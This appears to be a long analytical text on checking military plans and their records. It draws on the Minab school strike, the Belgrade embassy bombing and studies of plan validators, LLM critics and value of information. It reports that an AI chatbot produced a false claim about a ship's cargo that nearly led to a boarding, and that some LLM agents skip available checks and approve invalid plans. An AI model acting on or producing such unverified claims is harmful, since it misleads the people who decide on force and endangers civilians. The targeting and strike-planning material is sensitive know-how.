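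There was probably time to check the records. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders say that the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and that it probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. They would also expect human reviewers to have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If rechecking a target takes half an hour, which is only a guess, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, and 21 analysts could finish in two days of 12-hour shifts.

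American doctrine also includes vetting, a formal check of the intelligence behind a proposed target, separate from approval of the strike. The Decoder reports that this step is optional and that it is unclear whether anyone began it for the Iranian targets, although CENTCOM did review them before the campaign. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the laws of war also require this verification as far as feasible.

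### What remains disputed about Minab

Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. The lowest comes from a UN fact-finding mission, which found that more than 150 people were killed, about 120 of them children (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, identified victims by name, partly by reconstructing family trees, and recorded at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 dead, and Human Rights Watch cites an Iranian figure of at least 175.

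AP and CNN attribute different death tolls to Iranian state media. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 people killed, most of them children, while CNN gives 168 children and 14 teachers. The figure of 168 may have changed from the total to the number of children, or the reverse, between the first announcement and the later articles.

According to AP, the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or collateral damage from the attack on the base. This fits the account of outdated coordinates, because an accurate missile hits whatever is at the coordinates it was given. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. The US government rejected the findings and has not directly accepted responsibility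 for the strike.

The military has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from anonymous sources. According to members of Congress whom Cohen cites, a general from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April, and CENTCOM has held it since. AP's July reconstruction of the strike (2026) found no final accounting after more than 120 days, and the Pentagon had still released nothing by late September.

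Cohen's sources also criticised the handling of the evidence. Analysts normally assess strike damage in stages. In this case they finished the first two within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually goes through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that stage, but one of the sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. Only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

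Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon used Maven to help choose targets for the campaign, and that Maven contained Claude, Anthropic's language model. Semafor's sources blame people, saying that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was neither. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the strike with two earlier American ones in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten misidentified civilians in 2021. None of these accounts establishes whether Maven proposed the school as a target. Whether or not it did, any tool that ranks targets from the official database would have started from the same wrong classification.

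### The changes to Maven

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

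The open-source material may be the most useful addition, because much of it comes from outside the military's own databases. Some targeting experts cited by The Decoder hope for a system that automatically compares target data with services such as Google Maps and sends any discrepancy to a person. Such a comparison could find a school that appears on a public map but not in the target database. It would miss a school that is absent from both, and public maps can also be out of date.

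Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases. An analyst may discover through Maven that a building is now a school and remove it from the plan, but the old classification stays in the database until someone changes it. Another tool or headquarters can then use the old classification again. A reviewer who finds a wrong record therefore has to fix the plan and report the error to whoever maintains the database.

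Such corrections depend on old systems. According to The Decoder, the main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. At the hypothetical rate of 2 percent a year, 18 percent of ten-year-old records and 33 percent of twenty-year-old records would be wrong.

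More flags will help only if people act on them. If CNN's sources are right, the platform already produced warnings before Minab, and commanders could bypass them. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still fear that outdated intelligence could cause deadly errors.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Connecting the databases might have saved the school, because one of the systems held the analyst's note. It would not have prevented an earlier mistake, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three people during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July.

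The Central Intelligence Agency proposed a strike on the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. It had the street address but no exact location, so an officer estimated one from building numbers on nearby streets and mistakenly identified the Chinese embassy as the target. George Tenet, the CIA's director, acknowledged that this method was unsuitable for aiming bombs.

The staff then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near those coordinates. They missed the Chinese embassy because every database still listed its old address in another part of the city, which it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its location in the databases. Satellite images showed no flag or other marking that would have identified it.

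In Tenet's account, the database reviews did not catch the error because they could reveal a protected site only if somebody had recorded it in the right place. All the databases had the same outdated address, so searching several was no safer than searching one. Other reviewers examined the target's military value and the likely damage nearby, but assumed its location was correct.

Someone who knew Belgrade or had a current list of diplomatic addresses could have corrected the mistake. Tenet said that nobody consulted anyone who knew the building was not the procurement agency. One intelligence officer doubted the location and raised it with the military staff, but the attack went ahead. China's government has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

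At Minab, the wrong record described the target itself, whereas in Belgrade it described a protected site that happened to be at the chosen coordinates. Age limits therefore have to apply to records of embassies, schools and hospitals as well as targets. Staffs can easily neglect the records of protected sites, because nobody plans to attack those places.

Both failures also involved a shortage of people. Tenet told the committee that database upkeep had suffered as the agencies spread their workforce thin. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

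### A ship's cargo

A recent record can also be wrong. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The system reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the claim look like ordinary analysis.

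Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

The story relies on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters for the Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CENTCOM did not immediately respond either. Nobody has published the intelligence report or named the chatbot, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model misread the manifest, drew a bad inference from the intercepts or filled in missing information.

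Checking the report's origin probably would have caught this error, because the word "components" came from a chatbot's inference and not from anyone who had seen the cargo. An age limit would have missed it, since the report was recent. The officials who stopped the operation seem to have checked the origin, but only after the aircraft had taken off.

For the check to happen earlier, the next reader needs to see where each claim came from. The analyst could have labelled the cargo description as an AI inference and attached the manifest lines it was based on. A colleague could then have read those lines without first seeing the chatbot's answer. However, according to Schuler, military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

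Circulating such a report can also make its claim look better supported than it is. If three headquarters copy the report into their own summaries, a planner that searches for confirmation will find three documents that agree. All three trace back to a single chatbot answer, but a reviewer who only counts the documents would miss this.

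## What automatic feasibility checks can and cannot show

After tracing the records, the reviewer runs a program to check whether the plan is feasible. The check takes seconds and can prove that the plan breaks a rule. But the program usually takes its facts from the same knowledge base as the planner, so passing the check does not prove that the plan will work.

### How a check runs

The program needs the plan as a list of explicit actions with times. "One helicopter for station C" is too vague to test, so the staff or their software must expand it into take-offs, landings, refuelling stops and loading. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) divides the check into three tests, and a plan that fails any of them is invalid. Every line must be a properly formed action, each action's preconditions must hold in the situation produced by the earlier actions, and the goal must be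 met after the last action.

For the evacuation, the program keeps track of the time, each helicopter's position and fuel, the patients at each station and the stock at the refuelling point. Suppose a full tank lasts 60 minutes in the air and the crew need 15 minutes to load or unload ten patients. The first trip to C then looks like this:

| Minute | Event | Flying time left in tank | Patients at C | Condition tested |
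|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take-off from hospital | 60 min | 30 | Helicopter is at the hospital and fit to fly |
| 25 | Landing at refuelling point | 35 min | 30 | Point is open and has fuel |
| 30 | Take-off with full tank | 60 min | 30 | Tank holds no more than its capacity |
| 40 | Landing at C | 50 min | 30 | Landing site is usable |
| 55 | Take-off with patients | 50 min | 20 | No more than ten patients on board |
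| 90 | Landing at hospital | 15 min | 20 | Fuel has not run out |
| 105 | Unloaded and refuelled | 60 min | 20 | Helicopter is ready for the next lift |

The program repeats this for the other two lifts, which end at minute 315, or 5.25 hours. Each stop takes 25 minutes' worth of fuel from the refuelling point, so the point must stock at least 75 minutes' worth. The other two helicopters finish after five hours. The plan passes because every condition holds and all 120 patients reach the hospital within six hours.

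The check would have caught some serious mistakes. If the planner had forgotten the refuelling stop, the helicopter would leave C with 25 minutes of fuel for a 35-minute flight, and the program would reject the plan. But at minute 25 the program has to look up whether the refuelling point is open. It uses the same empty list of outages as the planner and makes the same closed-world assumption, so the agreement between the two programs is no evidence that the point is open.

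A pass therefore shows only that the plan is valid under the model the program was given (the starting facts, the rules and the goal), which may not match the real world. A fail also depends on the model, so the program could reject a good plan because nobody has deleted the record of an old outage.

A plan can pass an automatic feasibility check and still be a poor one. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compared plans written by language models with plans found by a search program. Even on tasks where the language models never produced an invalid plan, the search program scored 9.8 percentage points higher. In some scenarios, much of the gap came from valid plans with unnecessary or badly ordered steps.

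The main methods of checking differ in what they need and which errors they can find:

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | Actions, rules and starting facts in a formal language | Actions that cannot start, resources that run out, goals not reached | Wrong starting facts and rules that nobody entered |
| Constraint solver or model checker | Constraints written as logical formulas | Cases in which the plan breaks a constraint | Mistranslated constraints and rules that nobody entered |
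| Simulation against an opponent | Both sides' forces and a model of how the enemy behaves | Plans that a reacting enemy can defeat | Undiscovered forces and tactics outside the model |
| Language model as critic | The plan, rules and facts as text | Faulty steps and, possibly, missing considerations | Some faulty steps, and false facts in the text |

### Plan validators

The standard validator for plans in PDDL, the planning language described earlier, is a program called VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first built it to check several thousand plans from an international planning competition (*VAL*, 2004). VAL follows a plan action by action, much as in the table for the trip to C.

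Conditions that must hold throughout an action are harder to test, because they can hold at the start and the end but fail in between. One example in the paper requires t⁴ − 3t + 1 to stay above zero between t = 0 and t = 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL therefore calculates where such an expression crosses zero. In a military plan, the expression might represent the charge in a radio's battery or the fuel at a depot that several units use at once.

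Howey, Long and Fox (2005), in *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, applied VAL to the Mars lander Beagle 2, which had little battery power or data storage to spare. In their example, a planner wants to photograph a rock through the lander's microscope. VAL rejects the plan because the microscope is out of focus and the arm is not at the rock. It then proposes a focusing step and an arm movement. The focusing step also has an unmet condition, so the planner must run the check again after accepting it. The designers chose this arrangement so that a person could accept or reject each repair. The lander failed on arrival in December 2003, so the example shows how the tool works but not how well such plans would have worked on Mars.

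In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed, which is little help to a reviewer. Its more detailed output identifies the first action whose preconditions fail, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes. Later errors may remain hidden until someone corrects the first.

Validators can also contain errors. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found faulty plans that VAL accepted and correct ones that made it crash. They wrote another validator and gave a computer-checked proof that it follows their formal definition of a valid plan. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) extends this approach to plans whose actions take time. It argues that a validator should be simple enough for people to inspect more easily than the planner.

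Such a proof rules out many programming errors but does not address missing data. Abdulaziz and Lammich's definition includes the closed-world assumption, so even a flawless validator of this kind cannot return "unknown". If the list of outages is empty, it will treat the refuelling point as not closed.

### Constraint solvers and VeriPlan

A constraint solver can search for a case in which the plan breaks a rule. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, describe one version called bounded model checking, which looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps, k. It tries to make this whole formula true:

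Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Prop(s₀, …, sₖ)

The formula is true when s₀ is a possible starting situation, each later situation follows from the previous one by a permitted action, and the whole sequence lacks the required property. Any such sequence the solver finds is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the model contains no violation of that length.

This method suits incomplete data because the staff can leave a starting fact unspecified. If they allow the refuelling point to be either open or closed, the solver will find the case in which the last ten patients arrive after 7.5 hours. Someone still has to include the refuelling point in the model and mark its status as uncertain.

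Most people cannot write such formulas, so *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) combines a model checker with a language model. The user describes a task in ordinary English. GPT-4 drafts a plan and turns the user's requirements into formal rules, such as "A must happen before B" or "D must never happen". It translates the rules back into English, and the user confirms the correct ones and uses a slider to set how strict each should be. The model checker tests the plan against these rules and reports any broken ones to the user and GPT-4, which has up to three attempts per round to fix the plan.

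Twelve people tried the system on everyday tasks, such as cooking for a dinner party or escorting members of a quarrelling family to a counselling room without leaving certain pairs alone together. Each used four versions, which were the full system, one without sliders, one without the rule translator, and the language model alone. They rated the full system significantly higher than the language model alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. Removing the translator lowered the same three ratings, while removing the sliders significantly lowered only usefulness. Without the translator, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because they could not correct rules the system had misread.

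These ratings are evidence that people want to see and correct the rules behind a check. The study measured participants' opinions and did not count correct plans, so the ratings do not show whether the plans contained fewer errors.

The sliders would also need care in military use, because VeriPlan selects which rules to test partly at random and is less likely to select those the user has softened. A plan can therefore pass without being tested against a softened rule. That may be acceptable for a preference about which road to take, but not for a no-strike list. VeriPlan also tests only rules that the user has confirmed, so it would miss a host nation's ban on ammunition convoys if nobody had mentioned it.

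### Simulation against an opponent

A plan can satisfy every constraint on fuel and time and still fail because the enemy reacts. To test for this, Huang, Hu and colleagues (*IFPV*, 2026) built a system that writes air-strike plans with language models and runs them in a simulator. In the scenario, bombers and fighters attack a command centre behind several layers of air defence. A rule-based validator first checks the plan for problems such as a lack of ammunition. The simulated attackers then follow the plan exactly, while the opponent uses a specially trained language model to predict their flight paths and direct its fire. Because hits depend partly on chance, the simulator runs each plan many times.

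The full planning system succeeded in 86 percent of runs against a simple opponent, compared with 72 percent for plans that a single language model wrote in one step. Average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft with the one-step plans to 1.33 with the full system.

The results also depended heavily on the opponent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans for the easier scenario succeeded in 100 percent of runs against an opponent controlled by the general-purpose model GLM-5, but in 59 percent against the simple opponent and 48 percent against the one that predicted flight paths. A reviewer who sees only the result against GLM-5 could badly overestimate the plans.

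According to the paper's abstract, the predicting opponent raised the average suppression rate, the share of runs in which the plan fails, by 31.8 percent over a rule-based validator. The detailed results do not seem to support a gain that large. Across the eight combinations of planner and difficulty, the rate averaged 71.5 percent with the predicting opponent and 66.2 percent with the simple one, a relative increase of about 8 percent.

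Huang, Hu and colleagues also compared how human experts, a simulator and a language model ranked seven plans. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's except for the order of the top two. The language model, which judged the plans from their text, ranked fourth a plan that came sixth in the simulation. Seven plans are too few to establish how well experts rank plans, and the simulator's ranking could differ from how the plans would perform in a real battle.

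The simulator starts with the position, ammunition and weapons of every unit on both sides. Real staffs rarely know this much about an enemy. In the earlier example, the planner used the wrong range for the four new anti-aircraft batteries. If the simulator uses the same wrong range, the aircraft will pass them unharmed in every run. Staff would learn more by also adding batteries where the enemy might have hidden some. The paper leaves detecting deception to future work.

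### A language model as critic

The easiest check to set up is to ask a second language model to find faults in the plan, but early results were discouraging. In *ACPBench* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst at judging whether plans were valid. It answered only 52.5 percent of those multiple-choice questions correctly, and o1-preview reached 63 percent.

Newer models do far better when they have all the facts. Ramani and colleagues found that GPT-5, asked directly whether plans were valid, was right 99.59 percent of the time. When it translated each plan into a formal model for a separate program to check, accuracy fell to 95.89 percent, excluding the 6.87 percent of cases that produced no verdict. Some translations also passed the formal check without fully reflecting the original plan. A formal check therefore depends on an accurate translation, but it does produce a model that an expert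 can inspect.

How well a model checks its own plans depends partly on its instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, criticised and revised its own plans for stacking blocks. The share of correct plans rose from 49.8 to 89.3 percent, close to the 91.5 percent it reached with a validator's feedback. On a harder set of problems, the share rose from about 56 to 79.5 percent. The gain almost vanished when the researchers removed the definitions of the actions and the instructions to verify each action in turn. The model seldom rejected a correct plan. Its most common error was approving a wrong one, which is the more dangerous mistake in a military review.

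A model that checks a given plan well may answer related questions poorly. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1 percent on checking plans but 6.9 percent on questions about which actions could ever become possible. When the model was given a false list of the situations a series of actions could produce, its accuracy on questions about those situations fell by almost 23 percentage points. The study tested only open-weight models, and the strongest proprietary models may do better.

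Language models acting as agents also tend to skip checks they could make. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that agents passed up chances to inspect the current situation and rarely recognised impossible tasks. It recommends letting a validator block any action whose preconditions are not met. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* gives some idea of how often this would help. After one repair attempt, 23 percent of planning turns with the small model gpt-oss-20b still ended in an invalid plan, compared with 4 percent for GPT-5 mini.

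None of these experiments tested whether a critic could discover that a record was false. Even a critic that judged plans perfectly could approve the helicopter plan when given the empty list of outages. A language model might, however, generate the question of who last heard from the refuelling point, which VAL cannot do. It therefore makes sense to have the critic list the facts that the plan needs and the records lack, as well as judge whether the plan is valid. The reviewer can then look into those missing facts without having to trust the critic's verdict.

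### What to demand of the output

If the program reports only "pass", the reviewer has nothing to examine and may trust the result more than they should. The output should list every constraint the program tested, with the values it used, and every constraint it could not test for lack of data. It should also show whether "No protected sites within 500 metres" means that a survey found none or that the database has no entries for the area.

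The result should be pass, fail or unknown. The program tries every value that the unconfirmed facts could have. The plan passes if it satisfies all the constraints in every case, and fails if it breaks at least one constraint in every case. Otherwise, the result is unknown.

VAL returns only valid or invalid, but the staff can run it once for each combination of the unknown facts. Ten facts that could each be true or false give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can handle. Thirty give more than a billion, so a solver that searches for counterexamples is more practical.

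The program has to test the whole plan in each case because testing its parts separately can miss a failure that is certain to happen. In the earlier example, a scout reports that either the north road or the south road is mined. If the plan sends one convoy down each road, testing either road alone gives "unknown", but one of the convoys is sure to meet mines, so the plan fails.

The staff also have to decide which facts count as confirmed. Nobody can be certain that a helicopter's engine will keep running, so a program that required certainty would return "unknown" for every plan. The age limits described earlier offer a workable rule. A fact counts as confirmed if someone observed it within the limit, and becomes unknown after that.

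A check that returns "unknown" should give the reason. In Ramani and colleagues' experiment, "unknown" meant that the language model had produced a formal model with errors in its code, a problem that requires redoing the translation, not gathering more intelligence. They warn that counting such cases as valid can make a system look more reliable than it is. With the older GPT-4o, 35 percent of cases were "unknown", so a staff that treated them as passes would have let about a third of the plans through unchecked.

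For the helicopter plan, the refuelling point's status is the only unconfirmed fact if the other records are within their age limits and the point has enough fuel when open. The program tests both cases:

| Constraint | Point open | Point closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten patients per lift | Satisfied | Satisfied | Pass |
| Patients from A and B arrive within six hours | 5 h | 5 h | Pass |
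| Patients from C arrive within six hours | 5.25 h | 7.5 h | Unknown |

The whole plan changes from "pass" to "unknown", and the output shows that nobody has confirmed that the refuelling point is open.

The alternative plan, in which the helicopters share the trips to C, passes the same test whether the point is open (5.5 hours) or closed (exactly six hours). The original software would rank it lower because it finishes 15 minutes later when the point is open. Its pass also depends on the model's assumptions that the site further back has fuel and that no trip runs even a minute late.

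## Finding the missing facts that would change the plan

The check of the helicopter plan found one unknown fact, but a check of a day's air missions could find hundreds. Confirming 300 facts at ten minutes each would take one person 50 hours, and many of the early answers would be out of date by the end. The reviewer cannot confirm them all, so should start with those that could change the decision.

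Many missing facts could not change the plan. The evacuation plan counts 50 patients at A. If there are actually 43, the helicopter still makes five trips and everyone arrives on time. Even 58 patients would need only six trips, which take exactly six hours. A radio call to recount the patients would therefore probably not change the plan.

### Listing the assumptions

Finding these facts starts with listing the plan's assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method developed for the US Army at the research institute RAND. It counts an assumption as important only if the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption proved false. For example, the Army's concept for future warfare assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army had spent heavily on preparing for this, but it would operate in the same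 way if it had to fight alone on one occasion, so the assumption was not important in this sense. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the concept relied on them.

Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind that concept by reading the documents and interviewing the people who wrote them. Fifteen were stated and eight were implicit. Among the examples they published, only the implicit ones were arguably important. A reviewer who checks only the assumptions shown on the planner's settings page may therefore miss the most important ones.

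They suggest finding implicit assumptions by asking, for each choice in the plan, what would make it the right one. For example, the software sends one helicopter to each station. That is right only if one helicopter can move all the patients at its station within six hours, which depends on the number of patients, the places on board and the length of each trip.

A group can easily get stuck on this task. Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* describes planners who could not agree on which facts were relevant or which assumptions they needed. Their leader wished he had prepared something to focus them. The unknowns from the feasibility check can serve as a first draft of the list of missing facts.

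The staff should keep the list of assumptions after the plan is approved. Marine Corps University's *Develop Assumptions* advises staffs to record each assumption, track whether it is confirmed, and forward it to higher headquarters if possible. It also notes that operation plans contain assumptions but operation orders do not, so a unit that receives only the order cannot see the assumptions behind it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) calls for staffs to keep revising a plan as circumstances change, and they need the list to know which changes matter.

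### From break-even values to a ranking

For each uncertain quantity, the reviewer then looks for the break-even value, past which the plan fails or another plan becomes better. The helicopter serving C must make three trips in six hours, so the plan fails if a round trip takes more than 2 hours. The planned time is 1.75 hours, which leaves a margin of 15 minutes per trip. A closed refuelling point would raise the time to 2.5 hours, and the plan would fail.

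Next, the reviewer judges how likely the quantity is to cross its break-even value and how much harm would follow. Multiplying the two gives a rough ranking. The chances in this table are invented for the example:

| Uncertain quantity | Planned value | Plan fails if | Chance | Late patients if it fails | Expected late patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip to C | 1.75 h | Over 2 h | 30% | 10 | 3 |
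| Patients at B | 40 | Over 40 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Places per lift | 10 | Under 10 | 10% | 7 | 0.7 |
| Round trip to B | 1.25 h | Over 1.5 h | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Patients at A | 50 | Over 60 | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |

The trip to C comes first, as expected, but the second row shows a problem unrelated to fuel. The 40 patients at B exactly fill four lifts, so one more patient would require a fifth lift, which would end 15 minutes after the deadline.

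The staff can remove this risk without an enquiry by having the two helicopters serving A and B share the work. One can make three trips to A and two to B in 5.5 hours, while the other makes two to A and three to B in 5.75 hours. That leaves room for ten more patients from B. Even an important gap may not need an enquiry if the staff can easily change the plan so that it works whatever the answer is.

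For the third row, the checker needs to ask the crews whether stretchers reduce each lift to nine patients. If they do, the last four patients from B and the last three from C will arrive late.

In *The Joker Is Wild*, Marshall (2011) recommends similar tests for military assumptions generally. Marshall, a retired brigadier general, noted that American joint doctrine required assumptions to be valid but gave no method for testing them. He proposed colour ratings for how probable an assumption is, how critical it is to the plan, how much a small change in it would shift the outcome, how great the operational risk is, and how soon the staff need an answer. These ratings are quick to make, but two officers can easily mean different things by "unlikely". With a break-even value, they can discuss a definite question, such as whether a trip to C could take more than two hours.

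The highest-ranked missing facts should lead to a formal request for information. Commanders already keep a list of what they need to know for upcoming decisions, which the US military calls the commander's critical information requirements. Marshall argues that facts that would confirm or refute a planning assumption belong on this list.

### Two plans for station C

Multiplying the chance that a gap in the data will cause harm by the size of that harm shows how dangerous the gap is, but how useful it would be to close the gap depends on what other options the staff have.

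Suppose only one of the three helicopters can land at C, so they can't share the trips there as in the earlier alternative. The staff could instead send ambulances for ten of C's patients. The helicopter would then need only two trips, which take five hours even if it has to refuel further back. But the road is slow, and two of the ten would reach the hospital late whether or not the refuelling point is open.

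| Plan | Late patients if point open | Late patients if point closed |
|---|---|---|
| Original: three lifts from C | 0 | 10 |
| Ambulances: two lifts and the road | 2 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the point is closed. The original plan then has an expected 10p late patients, and the ambulance plan always has two. The plans tie when 10p = 2, or p = 0.2, and the original plan is better on average only if p is lower. At p = 0.3, the original plan has an expected three late patients, one more than the ambulance plan.

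These figures are averages over many such days. On any single day, the original plan delivers either everyone on time or ten people ninety minutes late. A commander who worries more about the bad case than the average might send the ambulances even if p were only 0.15. Counting late patients also treats someone who is ten minutes late the same as someone who is ninety minutes late, so the medical staff should say whether that is reasonable.

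Now suppose that the staff can learn the truth before choosing. If the point is open, they fly the original plan and nobody is late. If it is closed, they send the ambulances and two are late. Before they ask, the expected number is therefore 2p, or 0.6 at p = 0.3. Without the answer, the best they can do is two. The value of information is the difference, here 1.4 late patients. In general it is

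V(p) = min(10p, 2) − 2p

where min(10p, 2) is the result of the better plan without the answer.

| Chance that point is closed | Original plan | Ambulance plan | With the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The answer is worth most at the break-even point, where the staff have no good reason to prefer either plan. At 90 percent, the original plan has nine expected late patients, but a call to the fuel unit is worth only 0.2 because the staff should send the ambulances anyway and the call would rarely change their minds. If they had no ambulances and no other plan, the answer would be worth nothing for this decision. These values assume that the answer arrives in time to act on.

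### What an imperfect answer is worth

Howard (1966), an engineer at Stanford University, worked out the general theory with an example from business. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. All values in each range are equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant:

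| What the company learns | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27/96 | none |
| Its own costs | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the costs but 27 times as valuable to know, because the company can use it to decide whether to win the contract. A reviewer who always investigates the widest uncertainty first would often waste effort.

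Learning both facts is also worth more than the sum of their separate values (29/96 against 28/96). The difference is small here, but staff who rank gaps one at a time could miss a pair worth investigating together. In the evacuation, a report on the ambulance road is more useful to staff who also know whether they will need the ambulances.

Howard noted that the value of perfect knowledge is an upper limit on the value of any real enquiry. Suppose the staff ask a pilot about the refuelling point, and he is right nine times in ten, whether it is open or closed. If the chance that it is closed starts at p = 0.3, he will report it open 66 percent of the time. The chance that it is closed then falls to 4.5 percent, and the staff fly the original plan. When he reports it closed, the chance rises to 79 percent, and they send the ambulances. On average, 0.98 patients arrive late, so asking him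 prevents about 1.0 late arrivals, compared with 1.4 for perfect knowledge.

If he were right only six times in ten, asking him would be worth nothing. Even if he reported the point open, there would still be a 22 percent chance that it was closed, which is above the break-even value of 20 percent, so the staff would send the ambulances whatever he said. Before sending anyone to collect information, a reviewer can ask which answer would change the commander's choice. If no answer would, the effort should go elsewhere.

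Planning software could make the same calculation to decide what to ask its users. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the burden on the person answering. The method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats an agent's decision to interrupt a task with a question as the same kind of problem.

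Without such a method, models tend to ask generic, safe questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this to training, which usually rewards questions for sounding fluent rather than for reducing uncertainty. A model might ask "Are there any other constraints?" when "Has anyone refuelled at the forward point since this morning?" could decide between the two plans. None of these experiments involved military planning, where the person who answers may also be guessing.

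### Plans that tolerate wrong values

When the staff cannot get a fact, they can use robust planning, which searches for a plan that works well enough whatever the fact turns out to be. The simplest version assumes the worst for every uncertain value. This is safe but can make the expected outcome worse. In the evacuation, it would mean sending the ambulances even if the refuelling point had only a 1 percent chance of being closed. That would make two patients late for certain in order to avoid an expected 0.1 late patients.

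The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a less drastic rule. The staff give each uncertain value a range and then set a limit, written Γ (gamma), on how many values may take their worst level at once. For a plan with a time limit, the condition is

planned times + the Γ largest possible delays ≤ time limit

The optimiser accepts only plans that satisfy this constraint no matter which Γ of the uncertain values go wrong. If Γ is zero, it ignores uncertainty, and if Γ equals the number of uncertain values, it plans for all of them going wrong at once.

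Suppose a convoy drives six stretches of road. Each is planned to take 30 minutes but could take 45. The staff guess that each stretch has a 20 percent chance of delay, independently of the others.

| Γ | Time to allow | Chance that the convoy needs longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 h | 74% |
| 1 | 3.25 h | 34% |
| 2 | 3.5 h | 10% |
| 3 | 3.75 h | 2% |
| 6 | 4.5 h | 0% |

Protecting against three delays takes 45 minutes and removes nearly all the risk. Protecting against all six takes another 45 minutes, during which the trucks cannot carry anything else, and adds very little protection.

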